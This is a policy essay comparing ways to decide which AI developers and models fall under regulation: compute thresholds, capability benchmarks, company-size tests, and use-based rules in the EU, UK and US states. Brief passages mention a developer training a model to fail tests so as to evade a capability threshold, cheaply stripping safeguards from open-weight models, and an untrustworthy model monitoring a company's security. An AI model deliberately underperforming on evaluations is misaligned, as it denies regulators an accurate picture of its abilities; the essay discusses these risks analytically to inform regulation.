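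Few companies will reach either figure. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning uses around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the limit is deliberately high so that most developers can build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. But stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little compute, so someone who does this will stay far below the limit. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have treated a covered model as a new one after a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, which is not much stricter than the Commission's limit for a model the size of Developer A's.

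Training compute is harder to count when one model helps to train another. In its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to include the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples they discard. If a company generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and, more importantly, the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs they use for distillation.

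Suppose Developer B buys 10^12 tokens of answers from Developer A and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10^13 tokens in all. The training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the answers takes about two operations per token for each parameter of Developer A's model, or 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 2.8 × 10^24. That is less than a third of the compute that would trigger the EU's presumption, even though Developer A's model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If Developer B had bought all 10^13 tokens from Developer A, the total would have been about 1.2 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Distillation therefore triggers the presumption only when a company does a great deal of it. Developer B may also have to guess the figure for generation, because Developer A has no obvious reason to tell a customer how many parameters its model has.

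Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, describes other awkward cases. Some products pass a request through a chain of models. If regulators add up the compute of every model in the chain, a modest product may look dangerous. If they count each model separately, they may miss what the models can do together. Several parties may also train a model jointly, each on its own machines, with nobody holding the full record.

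Experts also disagree about whether post-training compute should count. The EU and SB 53 include it, but Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that counting post-training would force developers to recalculate with every new version. Their position was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now that post-training accounts for more of the gains in capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reported that there was still no agreed standard for measuring training compute.

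### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who wrote their paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for compute thresholds. They argue that a regulator cannot examine every model, so it needs an easy way to decide which ones deserve attention, and it must decide early enough to affect how developers train and release them.

Training compute suits a regulatory threshold better than the alternatives. A developer can calculate it from a few facts it already has, even before training. Outsiders such as cloud companies can help check the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold, with the same methods, gets a weaker and so usually less dangerous model. By contrast, if the threshold were a score on a particular test, a company could make a model do badly on that test while leaving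 its abilities intact.

A compute threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that in 2024, renting the chips cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for one of 10^25. They assumed a low rental price and left out salaries and earlier experiments, so the actual costs were higher. Few start-ups or universities could afford even $7 million.

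They call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They conclude that legislators should attach lighter duties to cruder triggers. Crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the government and investigate its model, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. A developer could take some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights from theft, but should be able to drop them if the model proves harmless.

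Other regulators already screen in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it fully assesses the ecological risk. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess their systemic risks, even if no one has shown that a particular platform does harm.

### What weakens the link to capability

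In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker then headed Cohere's research lab, and Cohere's policy paper draws heavily on her essay, so the two are not independent.

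Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 against 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP). Both figures are also well below 10^25 FLOP, a range in which neither the EU nor the United States expected severe risks to appear first. The comparison shows that methods and data improve, which Heim and Koessler accept, but it is weak evidence about frontier models.

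DeepSeek's V3 is a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as the leading closed models of its day, and training it took a third of the compute specified in the EU's threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could still argue in late 2024 that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That may remain true of the strongest model at any given time, but a rival can now come close with much less.

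Developer B did so by distillation. A developer can also spend more computing power when the model answers, a stage engineers call inference. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or produces many answers and picks the best, can solve problems it otherwise could not. Developer A's model uses about 10^15 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about 10^17 if it first reasons for 100,000 tokens. None of these operations count towards the training total. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra inference might make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. No existing compute-threshold regime attaches any duty to inference, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

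Heim and Koessler reply that improvements after pre-training have limits. They cite estimates that such techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would, and suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. Some techniques also work better on larger models, so the largest might keep their lead. Ord himself doubts that a model like GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference, which gives this some support. But a factor of 20 is larger than the gap between the EU's threshold and the American one. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and improved that much would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, and SB 53 would still not apply to it.

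Transformer suggested that regulators also count inference compute, or add a clause covering any model as capable as those above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. But Ord points out that the amount of inference depends on how someone uses the model. The developer cannot know it in advance, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The clause on similar capability avoids this problem, but a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, which takes away the main attraction of a compute threshold.

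In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball objects that a threshold gives AI developers one more reason to spend less on compute, which they already want to do because it is one of their largest costs. Banks, by contrast, still want to grow even though American banking law imposes heavier rules on those with more capital. Toner and Fist had a similar worry about accounting tricks. They compared compute thresholds with the rule that American banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

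Heim and Koessler have the stronger argument about a single training run, since Developer A gains little by stopping just short of 10^26 if its model ends up worse than its competitors'. But Ball is right about longer periods, because every developer eventually learns the better methods and can reach the same capability from below the threshold. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress and distinguish it from evasion. The distinction matters when judging whether a company has behaved badly, but it makes no difference to a regulator who needs to know about the model.

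Cohere adds that risk depends heavily on where people use a model. It compares compute to wattage, which is harmless in a lightbulb but dangerous in a loose live wire. Heim and Koessler agree, and would leave discrimination, copyright and similar problems to rules that apply regardless of a model's compute.

Some of the criticism has also become outdated since 2024. Hooker complained that governments had not specified what to count, but the Commission's guidelines now specify many of those details for the EU. She also wrote that no model in use met the American threshold, but within a year at least one did.

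The most important disagreement is about dangerous models that a compute threshold misses. The two-stage design handles harmless models above the threshold fairly well, because developers can test them and ask for relief, but it does nothing about dangerous models below it, which nobody has to examine. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk under a separate power. Using that power would depend on someone noticing the model first.

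Executive Order 14110 tried to solve this problem with a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many laboratories could cross a low threshold, and there was little research on whether more compute makes such tools more dangerous. Cohere noted that developers could also avoid the rule by limiting the share of biological data in training.

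Abandoning compute altogether would also create problems. Transformer points out that if regulators judged models only by their capabilities, every developer would have to pay for expensive tests, including thousands whose models obviously pose no severe risk. The number of users, another commonly suggested criterion, is unknown until after release. Ball would keep reporting requirements at the frontier, so his objection is to heavier duties. His position is therefore closer to Heim and Koessler's than the title of his essay suggests.

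### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the amount falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log(10) / log(r) years, or about 2.1 years when r is 3. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, about 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed would fall tenfold in about two and a half years. The estimate dates from before 2025, and the current rate may well be different.

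This rate is easy to confuse with the falling price of a query, which also depends on cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. Prices affect who can afford to use AI, but a regulator can learn very little from them about how much compute it takes to train a model with a given ability.

At the threefold rate, the compute needed to match Developer A's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model falls to 4 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.3 × 10^25 after two. A competitor could match the model without crossing the American threshold after about two months, and without crossing the EU's after about two years and three months. At the slower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, it would take a little over two months and about two years and eight months. So a threshold that only just covers a model will protect the public from that level of capability for a very short time, and the EU's lower threshold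 extends that protection by roughly two years.

Leading developers use more compute for each new model. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. In mid-2024 they placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU's threshold covered models at the frontier and the American one covered only models beyond it. They described a threshold below the frontier as a "very cautious approach" that risked burdening harmless models. If the growth they reported has continued, the EU's threshold is now below the frontier, although nobody chose to put it there.

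The number of models known or believed to exceed the threshold of 10^25 operations has grown. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported exceeding it. They also knew of a few others that analysts believed had done so, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI has since identified more than 30 models above the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. Extrapolation from earlier trends gives between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

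The American threshold is on the same path, a few years behind. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts cover only notable models and are likely to be too low once a threshold has fallen well behind the frontier, because developers publish less about their smaller models. The projections are also extrapolations, and a shortage of chips, money or data could slow the growth.

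Cheaper hardware also brings more companies over the threshold. According to figures that Heim and Koessler cite, the compute a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $7 million around 2031. This weakens the claim that a threshold spares small firms, though it does not make a model of a given size more dangerous.

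A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer advanced, while models below it gain the capability that first worried legislators. Lowering the threshold to account for better algorithms would extend regulation to universities and start-ups. Ball warned in 2024 that if a government instead keeps raising its threshold, it will end up regulating only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability without supervision.

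European governments have mostly worried that the threshold covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. In the meantime, the developer of an older or smaller model can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. This gives some relief, but each developer has to make its own case and officials have to review it.

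Some experts would have the threshold adjust automatically. Hooker proposed tying it to a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. Using a percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer planning a long training run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler version, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. A threshold of this kind would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models in the coming years, based on the same extrapolation that puts 165 models above the EU's fixed threshold.

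A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady by dropping older models as larger ones appear. Developer A's model would leave the regulated group once someone trained another with more than ten times its compute, even though its abilities had not changed since its release. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. If the concern is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, the law needs a trigger based on that ability, however little compute it comes to require.

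## Selecting models by capability or developers by size

To regulate models by capability, officials must turn a concern, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, into a test and a score. They can instead regulate any company big enough to build dangerous models, without classifying the models themselves. California, New York and Illinois have combined a company-size criterion with a compute threshold, while the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities or number of users.

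### From a dangerous ability to a threshold

AI companies adopted capability thresholds before governments did. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting who may use which models, notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all specify capabilities that require stronger safeguards.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using capability thresholds as a second stage after a compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler propose the same. Ideally, regulators would measure risk itself (the likelihood and severity of harm), but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI.

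Their method for setting a capability threshold nevertheless starts with deciding how much risk is acceptable. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Analysts then trace how a capability could lead to harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a government will accept one extra biological attack in a thousand years from a given model, and it thinks five groups a year would use the model to attempt an attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Biologists would have to design tests that show whether the model exceeds that limit. If the true number of groups is 50, the limit should be 0.002 percentage points.

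These invented figures show why Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. Governments hold the intelligence about attackers and companies know what their models can do, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk. Companies also benefit from low estimates. One remedy is to ask different experts about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, and combine their answers.

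But a threshold set without estimating the likelihood of harm can be far too strict or too lax. In 2024 most companies seemed to focus on whether an ability could cause great harm and to give little attention to how likely that was. They could therefore unintentionally tolerate much more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

### Tests and scores in the EU

The AI Act presents compute as evidence of "high-impact capabilities", so in principle officials could test for those capabilities directly. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe how to do so in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, which they wrote for the European Commission's research centre but which does not represent the Commission's position. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones available, so the proposal measures general ability and leaves particular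 dangers to other tests.

Their worked example uses four existing tests. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has hard mathematics problems and HumanEval has programming tasks. From the results of more than 30 models, a statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between them:

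S = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here S is the overall score, G is the model's result on GPQA-diamond, P its result on MMLU-Pro, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval, each written as a fraction. The regulator chooses a borderline model, and that model's score becomes the threshold. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the threshold is 0.99. An imaginary model that gets 45% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 88% on HumanEval scores 0.93, just below the threshold. Two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or about four questions, would put it over.

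Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing models in stages, so that weaker models need fewer tests. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and only models that also scored well enough in science and mathematics would go on to the rest, including expensive tests of software agents. Developers could run the tests themselves under fixed instructions. The regulator could repeat them, and if it got a substantially better result with the same methods, that result would replace the developer's.

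The Commission can also classify a model without relying on compute or a benchmark score. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the current text of that part of the AI Act, lets it designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include:

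- the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the number of registered business users and end-users

If a developer has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market. Officials still have to weigh the other criteria before classifying the model. They count users because some harms grow with use, whatever the model's abilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the research centre, gives the example of bias in a widely used model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer can ask for a designation to be reconsidered after six months if it has new reasons, and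 the Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

### Problems with capability tests

A capability threshold depends on test results, which are available only once a model exists. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require careful handling of training data if the developer learns that the law applies only after it has finished training. The same problem applies to protecting the weights during training. A capability threshold can still govern release, the step that matters most for open-weight models.

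Tests also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a test once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum score, and would review the tests and the threshold every six months. They suspected that HumanEval had reached that point by May 2025, before they published. A regulator starting today would need harder tests and a newer reference model. Developers would then face a changing threshold, and they cannot calculate a test score in advance as they can calculate compute.

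A model's general score is also an imperfect measure of its risk. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, warns that a model below the frontier in general ability may still help with a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about models trained on specialised data. Vanschoren, who also worked on the proposed EU score, would therefore add tests for specific harms. He would reserve the expensive ones for models that are generally capable or intended for high-risk uses. He describes cybersecurity testing as fairly mature, but says testing for harmful manipulation is at an early stage.

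The most serious problem is that a company can avoid regulation by getting its model to score low on the tests. It might train the model to fail certain questions, or test it with poor instructions and too few tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect companies to avoid this because a low score makes a product look weak. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, where companies compete for the best results, but they have less reason to worry about a low score for designing pathogens, a skill they don't advertise. For dangerous abilities, regulators need to run their own tests or have someone check the developer's. Keeping some questions secret would help too, and the US government has gone further by using a classified benchmark to define a "covered frontier model" for its testing scheme.

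Dean Ball, who had earlier criticised compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan make another objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, they argue, the company has a reason to avoid investigating. The public, which depends heavily on developers to find out what new models can do, would then learn less.

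This is a strong argument against using test results alone to decide whom the law covers. It is much weaker against the two-stage design that Koessler and colleagues favour, in which a developer must run the tests once it passes a compute threshold. The developer may still test carelessly, but it can't escape the duty by choosing not to test.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs, by contrast, change little once they leave the factory, so American law mainly regulates them one at a time. Frontier AI resembles banking because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

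Some risks do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check on their decisions. A law that only regulates how a company tests and releases its models would not address these risks.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a company has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own test, but someone with access to both could combine them. In another example, a developer uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk depends partly on the staff and other systems involved. If a company uses an untrustworthy model to build the model's successor or monitor the company's security, the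 fault can spread through everything the company makes.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another figure or count only spending on compute. Because the test includes planned spending, duties can begin before the company has trained a model. They continue whether or not it releases one, so the approach is well suited to regulating internal deployment.

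The proposal leaves the duties open, partly because its authors may disagree about them. They think some disclosure is warranted, and mention stricter options such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent audits or close supervision like that of nuclear plants. They also suggest that a company could report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous behaviour in all its systems, and again before any major decision, so that officials would no longer have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

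The definition of research spending would also cause disputes. The sample wording covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable AI that reasons about as well as a person or better. A company could describe some of its research as ordinary product development, and officials would have to examine its accounts to show otherwise. Still, disputes over whether a company spent $900 million or $1.1 billion on AI will involve only a few firms, while each new method can raise disputes about what counts as training compute.

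### Small rivals, shell companies and incumbents

The main weakness of a size test is that it misses small but capable developers. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a relatively small firm can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small if regulators count employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids that second problem by counting AI spending, but it could still miss a developer like DeepSeek. At the 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, renting the chips to train DeepSeek's V3 would have cost only a few million dollars.

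Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely. They would still want special rules for the leading companies, where new risks are likely to appear first, and would want society to invest heavily in defences such as more resilient infrastructure. They admit that they have no very good answer to the remaining risk. This gap is large because open-weight models may be less than a year behind the frontier, but compute thresholds have much the same gap. A regulator would need some form of capability test to fill it.

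Companies might also divide their research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. But courts and regulators already deal with this in other fields. Banking law, for instance, looks at which companies are under common control. There are also so few firms at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. These points answer the objection for subsidiaries, though perhaps less well for independent companies that each pay for part of a joint project.

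Selecting developers by size can also cover rich firms whose models are harmless. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a test based on total revenue or staff would cover a supermarket chain that was trying out AI. Counting only spending on advanced general-purpose AI would exclude the supermarket but still cover a company that spends $1 billion on a mediocre model. Regulating that company might do little for safety, although it could afford to file a report.

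Critics of regulation often worry that it protects incumbents, since large companies can more easily pay for lawyers and auditors. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and so reduces the pressure towards concentration. They are right about disclosure and similar duties, but their reply is less convincing if regulation also brings privileges. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving access to the newest chips only to companies that join the scheme. A new company could then struggle to compete until officials admitted it.

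### Compute plus revenue in three states

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches. The statute's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its models and report critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

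Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a similar mixture, in which a model brings the company under the law and the duties then cover the company's wider conduct. They thought it could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 goes part of the way, because a company's safety framework has to cover internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. The framework also has to define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies therefore write these thresholds themselves, and the thresholds affect how they manage a model but not whether the law applies to them.

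Illinois adopted the same two figures in SB 315, which its governor signed on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the definitions in the three states "materially identical". The Illinois law starts to take effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin the annual audits that distinguish it from the other two states' laws.

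New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to an article on JD Supra. It exempted universities doing academic research. It also expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, enough for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at the 2024 price. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A frontier model is now simply one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

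The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several states, but revenue predicts what a laboratory can build less well than spending does. The table below applies three triggers to five imaginary companies, including Developers A and B from the discussion of compute thresholds.

| Company | California's SB 53 | EU systemic-risk rules | $1 billion research test |
|---|---|---|---|
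| Developer A: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion AI research | All duties | Presumed to apply | Covered |
| Laboratory with the same model and research budget but no revenue | Basic duties | Presumed to apply if it offers the model in the EU | Covered |
| Laboratory with many models, none above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion AI research | None | Presumed to apply to models above 10^25 | Covered |
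| Developer B: distilled model of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, $50 million AI research | None | Only if its abilities qualify or the Commission designates it | Not covered |
| Bank with $20 billion revenue that builds on other companies' models | None | None | Not covered |

The second company shows the drawback of using revenue. A new laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it has a product, and in California it would not have to publish a safety framework or report on internal use. Even after its sales passed $500 million, the full duties would not begin until the following calendar year. But accountants already measure revenue, and using it protects small businesses, which was one of the legislature's aims.

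### Who is covered in 2026

Only California's version is in force in 2026. It almost certainly applies in full to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI passed the compute threshold with Grok-3. xAI's own sales hardly matter, because the law adds the revenue of companies under common control, including SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test, but whether the law covers them depends on how much compute they used to train their own models. Selling access to another company's model does not bring them under the law.

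California does not require developers to register, so there is no official list to settle doubtful cases. Latham & Watkins note that New York and Illinois will require registration from 2027. Until then, California depends largely on companies to decide for themselves whether they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that also let companies decide, and that may have failed because so few concluded that it applied to them.

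SB 53's definitions do not exclude foreign companies or open-weight models. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so a Chinese or European developer that released an open-weight model trained above the law's compute threshold could owe the same duties as OpenAI. But DeepSeek's V3 took only about a thirtieth of that compute. Alibaba, which also publishes open-weight models, has far more than $500 million in revenue, but its revenue matters only if it trains a model above the threshold. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a foreign developer has done so. Even if one has, a state attorney general may struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

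People who modify open-weight models are usually outside the law too. SB 53 applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that downloads a model trained with more than that and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning does not meet this test. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law either. If the original developer is abroad and the state cannot in practice enforce the law against it, neither that developer nor the companies using its model may have an enforceable duty to assess the model for catastrophic risk.

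In SB 53's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check the result. Those criteria favour compute and revenue over capability tests, so the department may find it easier to adjust the existing compute and revenue thresholds than to propose a test that would cover a small developer with a dangerous model.

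## Regulating deployment and use

A legislature can avoid the problem of the small developer with a dangerous model by regulating what people do with AI rather than regulating developers. Under use-based regulation, a bank that lets a model decide who gets a loan has legal duties because a wrong decision harms the applicant. Those duties don't depend on who trained the model or how much compute they used.

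### The case for regulating use

How much an error matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that gets one answer in twenty wrong is good enough to suggest recipes, but a hospital that used it to decide which patients could wait would soon hurt someone. A regulator therefore can't tell which rules are needed by testing the model alone. A rule on a particular use, such as hiring, also covers a simple scoring program as easily as a frontier model, and it does not go out of date when training methods improve.

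Governments already employ people who understand these settings. Medical regulators know how to judge a clinical trial and weigh a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. Banking supervisors can inspect a lender's records and order it to change its methods. A new agency for AI models would have to acquire this knowledge or work without it. Much of the law also exists already. For example, an employer who discriminates is usually liable whether a manager or a machine chose the candidates.

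Almost everything people do with a general-purpose model is harmless. If the law places heavy requirements on the model itself, people who use it for harmless tasks, such as translating a letter, help pay for precautions against biological weapons.

These arguments are persuasive for medical errors, discrimination and unfair credit decisions, but much weaker for the severe risks that led governments to single out frontier models. Someone who wants to make a pathogen does not work in a supervised setting or apply for a permit. Most countries already punish making biological weapons, so another rule against that use would add little. Rules on use also leave each hospital or bank to find a model's faults separately, even though only the developer is well placed to fix them.

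### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act defines high-risk systems in two ways. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The Act also lists particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic
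- education, including admissions and grading
- employment, including recruitment, promotion and dismissal
- essential services, such as public benefits, credit scoring and emergency calls
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and elections

Suppose a software firm uses Developer A's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The firm is the "provider" of a high-risk system. Before selling the tool, it must assess and reduce the risks, check that its data suit the purpose, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs and design it so that a person can overrule it. An employer that buys the tool is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Developer A is not responsible for the tool, but separate rules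 on general-purpose models require it to tell the firm what its model can and cannot do.

An employer can also become a provider by accident. If it uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it turns a general system into a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. A listed system is not high-risk if it has no material influence on decisions, for example because it only sorts documents by type. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the ranking tool remains high-risk.

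The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so nobody knows yet how well the categories work in practice. The categories are also fairly rigid, because the Commission can add uses within the eight areas on its own, but adding a ninth area requires new legislation. The list does not include designing proteins or searching software for vulnerabilities, two uses closely connected with the severe risks. The Act deals with those risks through its rules on general-purpose models.

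### The UK's sector-led approach

The UK relied even more heavily on existing regulators. In a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, Rishi Sunak's government proposed no new AI law or regulator. It asked existing regulators to use the powers they had to apply five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. For example, the medical devices regulator would judge whether a tool that reads X-rays was safe, and the Information Commissioner's Office would deal with the use of patients' data.

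Ministers thought a fixed list of high-risk sectors would cover too many AI systems. Their example was critical infrastructure, where one system might control a power network while another only looks for superficial scratches on machinery. A regulator that knows the industry can tell the two apart, and it can revise its guidance in months.

The weakness of the approach is that regulators can act only within their own remits. Recruitment, for example, has no single regulator in Britain, so responsibility for a tool that ranks job applicants is split between bodies that deal with equality, data protection and employment agencies. No sector regulator is responsible for supervising frontier developers. In February 2024 the government accepted that the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need their own binding rules. The Labour government elected that July promised legislation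 for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and regulators were still applying the principles under existing law.

The EU and the UK both focused first on how AI is used and later decided that they needed to address models as well. China instead imposes duties when providers offer an AI service to the public, and they may have to file the service with the authorities first.

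### California's SB 1047

In California, the disagreement over use led to the veto of SB 1047, a bill Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*. Before release, it had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, with outside auditors checking its work. It could not release or even use a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

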